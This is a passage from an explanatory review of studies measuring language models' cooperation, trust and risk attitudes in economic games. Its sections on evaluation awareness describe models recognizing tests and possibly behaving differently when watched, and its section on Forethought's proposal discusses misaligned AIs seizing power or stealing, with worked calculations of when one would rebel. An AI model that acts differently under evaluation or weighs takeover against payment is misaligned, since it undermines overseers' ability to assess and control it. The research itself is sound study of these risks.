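A model might also play badly because it has misread the rules. To check, Huynh and colleagues asked one player about the rules at three points in each of 150 games, using separate calls that didn't affect the game. All 3,600 answers were correct, but the questions only required finding a number in the prompt, such as the target or the chance of disaster.

They also asked the models which of two plans gives more cash on average. In the first, the player contributes 2 in every round and the group succeeds. In the second, it contributes nothing and the group fails. The second plan gives more on average when the risk is below 50% and less when it is above 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. The same players still contributed about 20 units at both low and high risk.

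This gap doesn't prove that the models ignored what they knew. A cautious player could agree that keeping the money pays more on average and still prefer to be safe. The question also includes whether the group will succeed, which a player has to guess during the game. And the researchers asked whether paying makes sense only at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%, not at zero risk, where the answer would be most useful.

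Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 answered correctly only 33% and 46% of the time. Qwen chose the second plan, paying nothing, in all 90 answers, even at a 90% risk, where that plan leaves 4 units on average instead of 20. Its payments were equally insensitive to risk but contradicted its answers, since it then paid 18 units.

Pham and coauthors (2026), whom Huynh and colleagues cite, ran a fuller check before interpreting how models play a simulated race to develop AI. They tested whether each model could recall the rules, keep track of the state of the game and calculate payoffs. Models sometimes recalled the rules correctly but calculated average payoffs poorly, so a quiz about the rules is not enough to rule out mistakes.

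### Even splits

Many of these payments are close to 20 units, an equal share of the target. An equal split is a **focal point**, an option that players choose because it stands out, so choosing it may have nothing to do with fairness. Huynh and colleagues say that an even split can reflect a focal point, and they cite as evidence Dodivers and Rafai (2025), who examined this possibility in ChatGPT's dictator game decisions.

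The original prompt in the collective-risk game hinted at the equal split twice: it mentioned an average of 2 per player per round and gave an example of someone who paid that amount. Deleting both hints did not significantly reduce any model's average payment. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid exactly 2 in every round in 97% of cases, though it could have calculated the equal split from the target. GPT-5.6 Luna paid the same on average but less evenly.

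Removing the hints led two of the models to pay more. Qwen3-235B's average payment rose from 18.4 units to 34.8, and Grok 4.20's rose from 35.3 to the full 40. Qwen's groups reached the target in all 30 games instead of none, but its average payoff fell from 10.8 units to 5.2 because it paid far more than the group needed. Counting only successes would show a great improvement in cooperation and miss this loss.

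Tripling the gift in a dictator game helps distinguish the pull of a focal point, here an even split of the original money, from a wish for equal payoffs. When nothing multiplies the gift, a dictator with $10 gives $5 for either reason. When the gift is tripled, a dictator who wants equal payoffs should give only $2.50, which leaves both players with $7.50. One who is drawn to the even split still gives $5 and ends up with $5 to the other player's $15.

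### Habits in mixed groups

In 1,500 further games, Huynh and colleagues combined two models in each group. All players in a group share the same pool and face the same lottery, so a player who pays less always earns more than the others, unless everyone is certain to lose everything. Grok 4.20 paid more than every model it played with and therefore earned less, by as much as 14.5 units when playing with GPT-5.6 Luna. Its overpayment still helped others. Groups of five Qwen3-235B players and one Grok reached the target in 25 of 30 games, while groups that combined Qwen with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached it in only 9% of games.

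Groups with five Grok players also revealed a difference between models that had looked alike. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and Luna all gave less than their equal share in these groups. Claude and Gemini mostly did so by stopping once the pool was full, but Luna gave less from the start. Luna gave only 10.5 units on average, compared with 19.1 when its partners were five copies of some other model. Luna thus took advantage of generous partners, which games among its own copies could not show.

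Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copy models that earn more. In a population of six agents who all play together, copying favors Qwen, which pays slightly less than most of its partners. At a 90% risk, the models favored by copying reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. With 30 agents in changing groups, copying favors Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, because Qwen's missed payments also reduce its own earnings and many Gemini players are in groups that succeed. Gemini pays 20 units at both of these risks, the same as when there is no risk.

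## Wording, familiar games and awareness of being tested

Rewording the collective-risk game without changing its rules cut Grok 4.20's average payment by about 40%. This sensitivity is a problem for all the methods described so far, because each compares a model's choices in two situations and attributes the difference to a motive, a belief or a habit. The difference may also come from the phrasing, the model's familiarity with the game from its training data, or signs that it is being tested.

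### The same game in other words

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt layout alone in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the lone cooperator got 0. Every prompt described the player as strategic and eager to maximize its payoff, but the description was written as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. Pairs given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the prose.

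Against a program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round when the prompt used a table than when it used prose. Defecting against such a partner earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so this is the largest possible difference. The model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose. The two prompts had the same content, so a fixed risk attitude or social preference can't explain the change.

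The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Moral language in the game's instructions also raised cooperation. The way the prompt displayed earlier rounds mostly had effects of less than 10 points.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 realistic dilemmas, such as whether a defense minister should agree to limit autonomous weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both copies of a model cooperated 47% of the time. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the cooperative outcome in only 8% of the stories, so its stability in the layout experiment may simply reflect how rarely it cooperates.

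Removing the story from a game can change the situation as well as the wording. A war would hurt civilians who don't appear in the payoff table, so a kind agent has a reason to act differently when the war story is removed. Ye and colleagues therefore separate changes to the situation from changes to its presentation, such as shuffling the order of the options. In games where two copies of an agent only had to pick the same option, shuffling lowered their success by 10.5 points, which suggests that some had been choosing whichever option came first.

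Some behavior stays the same when the prompt is reworded. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens to a public good whether the prompt described an abstract game or a community project. Among copies of o1-mini, the share of free riders fell from 69% in the abstract game to 46% in the community project. The paper treats this as broadly the same behavior, but the drop is as large as many effects that researchers attribute to motives.

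The way to detect such effects is to write several equivalent prompts before seeing any results, run them all and report each one.

### Instructions about character

Telling a chatbot what character to play can affect its behavior more than the choice of model does. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The trustor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, which the experimenters tripled. The chatbots played without a persona, then as a selfish player and as an unselfish one. The researchers compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment, whom they classified as selfish or unselfish by how much they had given in a dictator game. The table shows the average share of points sent in a single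 round.

| Trustor | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% |
| People | about 49% | about 66% |

Without a persona, all three chatbots sent about half, as people did. Across the study, changing the persona altered play 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model. ChatGPT-4 and Claude also exaggerated the difference between selfish and unselfish players, which was only about 17 points among people. As with GPT-4's personas, this mostly shows how the chatbots portray such characters.

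The AI agents responded erratically to changed rules. In one version of the game, the same partners played six rounds. In another, a die roll after each round could end the game early, so it lasted four rounds on average. A selfish trustor has more reason to build a good reputation in a longer game, so it should send more in the version with the die than in a single round, but less than in the six-round game. As a selfish player, Claude sent 20% in the single round, 66% in the six-round game and 18% in the version with the die.

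When a partner returned 10 percentage points more in the six-round game, people raised their next transfer by about 14 points. Without a persona, ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted, and Claude sent about 2 points less. Ou and colleagues conclude that such responses were random and did not reflect stable traits. Newer models can adapt to their partners. In the collective-risk game, partner type explained most of the variation in what four of the five 2026 models paid.

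### Games from the textbook

Many textbooks and articles describe the prisoner's dilemma and the results of human experiments with it. A model trained on them could give a typical human answer, or the textbook solution, without weighing the payoffs. Researchers can test for this by disguising the game, changing its numbers or inventing a new game.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open models from 2024 on the prisoner's dilemma, disguising the game in stages. It first removed the game's name, then replaced each payoff *x* with 2*x* + 1, and finally relabeled "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square". None of these changes affects which action gives the higher payoff. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

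| Model | Named game | No name | New payoffs too | New labels too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 51% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 89% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the prompt used the word "cooperate". Without it, their choices became erratic, with averages not far from those of random choice. Llama-3-8B defected when the game was named, which is the textbook solution, but often cooperated when the name was removed. Neither pattern looks like a stable concern for the partner. In six newly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time, but the payoffs also differed, so even an agent that cared about its partner might have cooperated less.

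Neutral labels may no longer prevent models from recognizing a famous game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used arbitrary labels such as "Option J" and "Option F" but kept the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a published example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it would "cooperate" and chose Option J. It had worked out which option was cooperative and may well have recognized the game.

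Changing the numbers gives a sharper test when theory predicts no change in behavior. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This shouldn't affect a selfish, risk-neutral agent, an agent that gives a fixed weight to its partner's payoff, or an agent that follows a default. The prompts also told the model either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

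| Model | Range of cooperation across factors | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37–45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44–68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68–87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40–49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27–91% | −44 | −30 |

The negative numbers mean that models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. One possible reason is that they misread the payoffs, which were penalties. If both players chose Option A, each got a penalty of 6, and if both chose B, each got 2. If they chose differently, the one who chose A got 0 and the other got 10. Option B is therefore the cooperative choice. But if a model took the penalties for rewards, B would always give it the higher payoff, so a "selfish" player would choose B and be recorded as cooperating.

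Han and colleagues verified the scoring, but this doesn't show that the models understood the game. The researchers suggest other explanations, including the unusual appearance of small decimals and differences in how developers train their models. Asking each model which option gives it the lower penalty would directly test whether it misread the penalties.

Within every model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. The same group's earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), reported that the prompt's language could sometimes matter as much as the choice of model.

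Rewording a test may not be enough to rule out memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from a widely used knowledge test that paraphrasing counters word-for-word recall, but detecting more diffuse memorization requires new material.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) created such material by combining features of a simple money-request game into 883,320 new games. It drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, GPT-4o gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability with instructions based on a theory of strategic reasoning as without them. The model thus predicted play in unfamiliar games better with a tested theory than with its general knowledge of human behavior alone. The study concerned predictions of human play, but the same design could test a model's own motives. A researcher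 could estimate the model's risk attitude and concern for others in a few games, then see whether those estimates predict its choices in a random sample of new ones.

### Recognizing a test

Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.50. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

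Test awareness doesn't always appear in a model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models studied. Cobben and colleagues found signs of test awareness in only 0.34% of the written reasoning in their dilemmas, but Li and colleagues treat such figures as a lower bound on test awareness.

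Evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied among models. In other work it cites, inserting or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the ability to recognize a test varied independently of the ability to act on that recognition. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

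Recognizing a test could bias a model's measured kindness in either direction. The model might act generously because it is being observed, or selfishly because it concludes that the partner doesn't exist and nobody can lose money. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 60% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of laboratory conversations and 10% of real ones, it cooperates 84% of the time in the laboratory and 63% in real conversations. Recognizing a test could also bias measured caution, because a model might accept a risky bet more readily if it thinks the money is imaginary.

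Comparisons between games are more reliable than absolute levels. If awareness of being tested raises transfers by $2 in both the trust game and the dictator game, the difference in transfers stays the same. It changes only if awareness affects one game more than the other.

To check for this bias, a researcher can present the same choice in prompts that look more or less like tests, such as a table of points and an email thread about sharing a delivery slot. In separate conversations, the researcher can ask the model to rate how much each prompt seems like a test. If cooperation rises with that rating, awareness of being tested may be inflating cooperation. The prompts also differ in wording, which could also affect cooperation, so the researcher needs several prompts at each level of realism.

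### A thousand answers from one model

Suppose a model cooperates in 600 of 1,000 conversations that begin with the same prompt. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 63%. A researcher then writes nine more prompts with the same payoffs and runs each 1,000 times. Across all ten prompts, the cooperation rates are 22%, 35%, 41%, 48%, 55%, 60%, 66%, 71%, 82% and 90%.

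The average is 57%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across wordings. Its standard error is 21/√10, or 6.7 points, so the 95% range for the average is 42% to 72%. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of only 0.5 points. For a single new wording, the predicted rate ranges from 7% to 100%.

Running each of the ten prompts more than 100 times would hardly reduce the standard error. With 100 runs each, it is 6.8 points, almost as low as with 1,000, and the experiment takes no more computation than the original. Research on dilemmas also shows that changing the prompt can affect scores much more than rerunning it. When Cobben and colleagues reran 13 models five times, the overall score varied by only 1.6 points, but adding numerical payoffs to stories about conflict lowered several models' scores by 15 to 30 points.

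Answers within a conversation can also be correlated. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each chatbot and persona, but each request produced 30 games, so they made only about 20 requests. If two games from the same request have a correlation of 0.5, then 660 games carry as much information as 660/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 43, independent ones.

The unit of analysis should be the wording for claims about how one model behaves across prompts, and the model for claims about language models in general. Affonso's study has 51,906 trials but only 25 models, from seven developers. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, so they may be closer to one independent case than to four.

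A model doesn't gain or lose the money described in a prompt, so an estimate of its risk aversion or generosity describes only which preferences would reproduce its answers. The model may use a real budget differently. A researcher could give the choice real consequences by giving an agent 20 searches to finish its own task and letting it donate some to another agent, because donating would reduce its chance of completing the task.

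### How stable a disposition has to be

Framing affects people too. People were more trusting when they already had a partner in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, and they sent less when they played the dictator games first in Ashraf and colleagues' study. Few economists conclude from such effects that people have no social preferences, so some sensitivity to wording can't rule out social preferences in a model.

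Ye and colleagues accept that all empirical methods are sensitive to design choices, but reply that other fields have developed ways to measure and control this sensitivity, and that research on language models needs its own. The size and direction of the effects also matter. Han and colleagues note that changing the stakes usually affects people modestly and mostly in the same direction within a game, whereas it shifted the models' behavior in opposite directions. The 76-point effect of layout on GPT-5.2 is larger than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

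Reliability, the measure applied earlier to risk tasks, can also set a standard here. Suppose that models' averages over many wordings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each wording shifts each model's score independently with a standard deviation of 21 points. With one wording, reliability is 20²/(20² + 21²), or 0.48. Averaging over five wordings raises it to 0.82, and averaging over ten raises it to 0.90.

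But an average across wordings can hide a model that always cooperates with half of them and never with the other half. The model's response to incentives should therefore be stable as well. A reasonable standard would require a reliability of at least 0.8 across wordings that include disguised and new games. It would also require that meaningful changes, such as a larger loss from betrayal, move the model's behavior in the same direction in at least nine of ten wordings, and that these effects be larger than the differences between equivalent prompts. A model that met this standard in abstract games would have shown a disposition only in those games, so realistic tasks would need their own test.

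Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Han and colleagues changed the scale of the payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of the five models, with results that varied by 8 points. Changing the layout of a persona, however, shifted its results by 77 points.

Stability within one model also doesn't carry over to its successors. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that replaces one version with the next would have to measure the new version's cooperation again.

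## Changing one component at a time inside a model

Retraining can unintentionally change how much a model cooperates. Researchers can also deliberately make a model more cautious, without changing its beliefs or social motives, and see whether it cooperates less. Economists have no good way to do this with people, because they can measure a person's risk attitude but can't set it.

### Three checks on an intervention

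Such an experiment shows the effect of risk attitude only if the model's beliefs and social preferences stay the same. In the trust game from the worked example, a risk-neutral model that values each of its partner's points at a tenth of one of its own has a threshold of 0.13 for trusting. It estimates a 0.20 chance that its partner is honest, so it trusts. At least three changes would make it stop trusting, and the table shows how other tests can distinguish them. The gamble has no partner, and refusing it pays 10.

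| What the intervention changes | Trust game | Gamble for 15 or 8, 40% chance of 15 | Stated chance of honesty | Pays 1 point to give its partner 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trusts | Accepts | 0.20 | Yes |
| Risk aversion rises from 0 to 3 | Keeps | Refuses | 0.20 | Yes |
| Belief in honesty falls to 0.10 | Keeps | Accepts | 0.10 | Yes |
| Concern for the partner falls to zero | Keeps | Accepts | 0.20 | No |

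If caution is the cause, the model's choices in the gamble should change, but its stated belief and how much it gives should not. The change should also be the right size. Raising *r* from 0 to 3 should move this model's threshold from 0.29 to 0.50 in the gamble, but only from 0.13 to 0.23 in the trust game.

The dictator check doesn't perfectly isolate regard for others. Suppose a dictator has $10, the experimenter triples the gift, and the dictator maximizes its own utility plus 0.2 times its partner's. It gives $1.67 if both utilities have *r* = 1 and $2.05 if both have *r* = 2. A small change in giving can therefore occur without a change in regard for others.

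Researchers also need a control, such as an irrelevant sentence in the prompt or training on unrelated text, because almost any intervention might shift a model's choices a little.

### Telling a model to be cautious

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence to the prompt. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, had Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B play a stag hunt on a small grid. Catching the stag together earned 5 points and catching a hare earned 1, so a risk-neutral hunter would do better hunting the stag if the partner was more than 20% likely to help. The prompt gave each hunter's distance from the stag and from the nearest hare. In some runs, it also said "You are risk averse" or told the model to seek risk. Both models shifted in the expected direction.

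To measure this, Justus and Baber subtracted the number of stag choices from the number of hare choices, divided by the 15 grids, and called the result a risk index. But this index only measures how often the model cooperates, so it can't show that risk attitude caused the change. In their published example, the partner stands one step from the stag, and the model told to be risk-averse chooses the hare. The model may have become more cautious, come to doubt that its partner would wait, or matched the words "risk averse" to the option that textbooks call safe. Offering the model a lottery with the same payoffs and asking it which target it expected its partner to pursue would have helped to separate these explanations.

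In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured agents' risk-taking alone before pairing them. They used 800 copies of one model, Llama-3.3-70B. In each round, an agent chose one of nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9, but a predator attacked more often at higher-numbered locations, and each attack took away 10 points. Agents spent 120 rounds alone learning the odds. They then played 60 rounds in pairs, in which both players went to the midpoint between their choices and received the same payoff.

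The agents had risk-averse, neutral or risky personas, but the "risk-averse" text described risk neutrality, with the instruction that "the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff". Okada and colleagues had also tried two texts that did describe avoiding risk, but dropped them because every agent that received either one stayed at location 1 in every round. They kept the average-payoff text because it produced fairly cautious play. The last two columns of the table come from a preliminary test with 50 agents per persona.

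| Persona label | Average location alone | Points per round alone | Fitted risk parameter (1 = neutral) | Fitted learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 3.1 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Neutral | 4.5 | 12.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Risky | 7.2 | 14.7 | 1.40 | 0.45 |

The agents told to seek the highest average payoff earned the least. They may have overreacted to early attacks, which would fit their high learning rate. The personas therefore seem to have changed how agents formed beliefs as well as how they treated risk, unless the statistical model can't separate the two effects. A persona can also change an agent's goal, as the instruction to care only about its own payoff did in the collective-risk game.

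In pairs, the more cautious agent moved 0.67 locations toward its partner on average, and the bolder one moved 0.36. Among people, the bolder player moved more, 0.54 locations against 0.34. Moving forward also earned the cautious agents more points, so their larger shift isn't clear evidence that they were more accommodating. Agents with the "risk-averse" persona earned 7.7 points per round alone and 15.9 when paired with a risky partner.

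Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight agents gave to their partner's expected choice. The average was 0.39 in pairs of "risk-averse" and neutral agents, 0.12 in pairs of "risk-averse" and risky ones, and zero in pairs of neutral and risky ones. A stable regard for others shouldn't depend so much on who is in the pair. Since both players always received the same payoff, this weight measures how closely an agent follows its partner and is weak evidence of kindness.

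### Training for good behavior

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and this may make them cautious as a side effect. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) tested 50 models on five risk tasks and compared the results with an outside ranking of model safety. Models ranked as safer tended to take fewer risks, but the ranking explained only 8% to 9% of the variation in the two main comparisons.

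Five models were then trained further on 178 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A 10% rise in a model's score on ethics questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, depending on the task. This estimate comes from only these five of the 50 models, all of them older, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral-7B changed by far the most, from answering about half of the ethics questions correctly before the training to nearly all of them afterward, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

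One task offered $10 and a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average, so a risk-neutral agent should bet everything. Ouyang and colleagues also told the models which risk attitude to adopt. These are the average amounts that versions of Mistral bet:

| Told to be | Original | Trained on harmlessness only | Trained on all three |
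|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-loving | $8.16 | $9.00 | $0 |
| Risk-neutral | $7.16 | $4.39 | $0 |
| Risk-averse | $1.78 | $0.10 | $0 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that training creates a lasting caution that prompts can't easily override. The last column fits that conclusion, but it also looks like a default answer. The same version nearly stopped making useful forecasts of company investment, with an average forecast of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.124 for the original. The version trained only on harmlessness still responded to instructions about risk, and more strongly than the original did.

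The training may have changed beliefs too. Mistral's score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%, and the researchers think the training may have made the model more pessimistic. They compared each trained model only with its original, so the results don't show whether brief training on unrelated examples would have had the same effect.

If training does raise risk aversion, it could make a model look less trusting without changing its regard for others. For the selfish trustor described earlier, raising *r* from 1 to 2 nearly halved the amount sent, even though its expectations of its partner stayed the same. A researcher who ran only a trust game might report that safety training had damaged the model's trust in people.

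The study by Ouyang and colleagues makes this possible but doesn't establish it. Their risk tasks involved the model alone, with no partner to trust or give money to. Training for harmlessness is also meant to change how a model treats others, so its social preferences are unlikely to stay fixed. Greater caution and greater kindness could cancel out, as they did for one agent in the worked example, leaving behavior in the trust game unchanged.

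### Steering the internal activity

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text it is processing, while the model runs. Researchers compare the activations that go with cautious answers to those that go with bold ones and find a direction *v* that separates them. They then replace the activations *h* with *h* + *kv*, where the size of *k* sets the strength of the change and its sign determines whether the change is toward cautious or bold answers.

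*Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen, 2025) found such a direction in several models. A model's position along it reliably predicted its lottery choices, and small pushes along it shifted the model's behavior in the expected way. The same pushes had only a weak effect on giving in the dictator game, and the effect varied by model. Leng and Nguyen conclude that models represent social motives largely separately from risk.

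This is the best evidence so far that researchers can change a model's risk attitude while barely affecting its regard for others. The weak effect on dictator giving would be more convincing if steering along a direction for generosity changed giving in the same prompts. Otherwise, the models might just be splitting the money by habit. Leng and Nguyen studied lotteries, patience and dictator giving, so we don't yet know whether the same steering changes trust or what a model expects of its partner.

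Pushing a model toward caution did make it discount future rewards more heavily, whereas cautious people tend to be more patient. Some of this effect could come from measuring patience without accounting for risk aversion. Suppose an agent gives next year's utility 90% of the weight of today's. To give up $100 today, it needs about $111 next year if it is risk-neutral, but about $123 if its utility is the square root of the amount. A researcher who assumed both agents were risk-neutral would call the second less patient, although both discount future utility equally.

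If the impatience is real, it is another confound in repeated games. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, and a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. A selfish player who weights each round at *d* times the one before should cooperate if

65/(1 − *d*) ≥ 90 + 25*d*/(1 − *d*), which gives *d* ≥ 25/65, or about 0.38.

If steering lowered *d* from 0.5 to 0.3, this player would stop cooperating because it had become less patient, even though it was certain about its partner. Single-round games avoid this problem.

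### Paying cautious AIs to cooperate

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making AIs risk-averse. They worry that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might try to seize power because it has nothing to lose. Developers could pay it to cooperate instead, but a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe, while a sufficiently risk-averse one would settle for very little.

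They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, in which a wealth of *w* dollars has the value 1 − e^(−*αw*). Under this formula, what the AI already owns doesn't affect its choices between gambles. Suppose it expects a rebellion to succeed with probability *s* and leave it with nothing otherwise. It also expects humans to keep a promise to pay *x* dollars with probability *h*. Because even unlimited wealth is worth at most 1, it cooperates if

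*h*(1 − e^(−*αx*)) > *s*, which gives *x* > −ln(1 − *s*/*h*)/*α*.

With *s* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.01, the minimum offers are as follows.

| Chance that humans pay | Risk-averse AI | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $393 | 98% of the universe |
| 60% | $179 | 83% of the universe |
| 90% | $81 | 56% of the universe |

Forethought calculates that the first offer amounts to about 10 cents a day. Even an AI with a ten-thousandth of this risk aversion would accept about $4 million. Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal. Suppose an AI can either try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates when its risk aversion, *α*, is 0.01 but steals once *α* exceeds about 0.07.

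This argument doesn't require the AI to care about people. An AI that gives nothing in every dictator game could still keep the deal, but its cooperation would then depend on the odds. If it thinks it has a 52% chance of rebelling successfully and a 51% chance of being paid, no offer is large enough. Forethought accepts that the plan fails for AIs that are nearly certain to win, but expects it to work on earlier, less powerful ones.

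A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the plan would remove the warning that failed rebellions provide, because AIs would wait until nobody could stop them. The reply was that developers could pay AIs to reveal their misalignment, which would serve as a warning without the damage of a failed rebellion.

Other critics doubt that cooperation is the safe choice. An AI might expect a rival AI to seize control, or its developers to stop paying. If it therefore put the chance of payment below 50%, the same risk aversion would make it favor rebellion. Forethought answers that small payments are easy to promise credibly, and that developers can build a long record of making them. This may work, but the plan then depends on the AI's beliefs as much as on its caution.

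The plan also works only if caution learned in small gambles carries over to enormous ones, since nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes. But those stakes were hypothetical, so Holt and Laury's warning about imaginary payoffs also applies.

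*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) used a different method on four open models. The researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to a copy of each model, and trained the original to answer like the copy without being shown the description. In one test question, a model with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. The researchers call the first option "cooperate", but the gamble has no partner. A high "cooperation rate" on this test is therefore evidence of caution, but not of how the model treats others.

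The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, at least in the original question format. When Dhoot and colleagues tested gambles close to the intended threshold, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time, which suggests that it learned to refuse gambles more than it learned a particular degree of risk aversion. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, consistent with Leng and Nguyen's findings. Power-seeking changed only modestly. The tests for side effects didn't include a dictator game or a trust game, so they can't show whether the models' concern for others changed.

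Critics also worry that very cautious AIs would be less useful, because running a company or a research program means taking risks. Forethought replies that developers could reward an AI for taking sensible risks with its employer's money, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own. However, the AI's caution may carry over to its employer's money. In experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, caution spread to some extent to choices about a user's money.

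Risk aversion can discourage an AI from trusting as well as from rebelling. If the worked example pays in dollars, a selfish AI with *α* = 0.01 needs at least a 29% chance that its partner is honest before it will trust them, almost the same as a risk-neutral AI. If every payoff is 100 times larger, so that keeping the money pays $1,000, it needs 87%. A trust game played for a few dollars would therefore not distinguish this AI from a risk-neutral one.

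## Estimating all the components together

The methods described so far isolate one cause of cooperation at a time. Because the causes of a yes-or-no choice interact, combining the results into percentages usually means little, as in a report that a model's trust is 60% expectation, 30% kindness and 10% willingness to take risks.

### Why shares of trust don't add up

In the worked example, keeping pays (10, 10), honored trust (15, 15) and betrayed trust (8, 22). Suppose a risk-neutral trustor values its partner's points at a tenth of its own and puts the chance of honesty at 0.2. It trusts, because its altruism lowers the chance of honesty it requires to 0.13. Without the altruism, it would require 0.29 and would keep its money. It would also keep its money if it put the chance of honesty at zero, since betrayed trust is worth 10.2 to it and keeping is worth 11. Removing either the altruism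 or the belief in possible honesty therefore ends the trust. If each cause's share is measured by how much trust is lost when it is removed, both get 100% and the shares add up to 200%.

The table compares this agent with two others that also trust.

| Weight on partner's payoff | Belief in honesty | Without altruism | Without hope of a return | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
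| 0.1 | 0.5 | Trusts | Keeps | Keeps |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Trusts | Trusts | Keeps |

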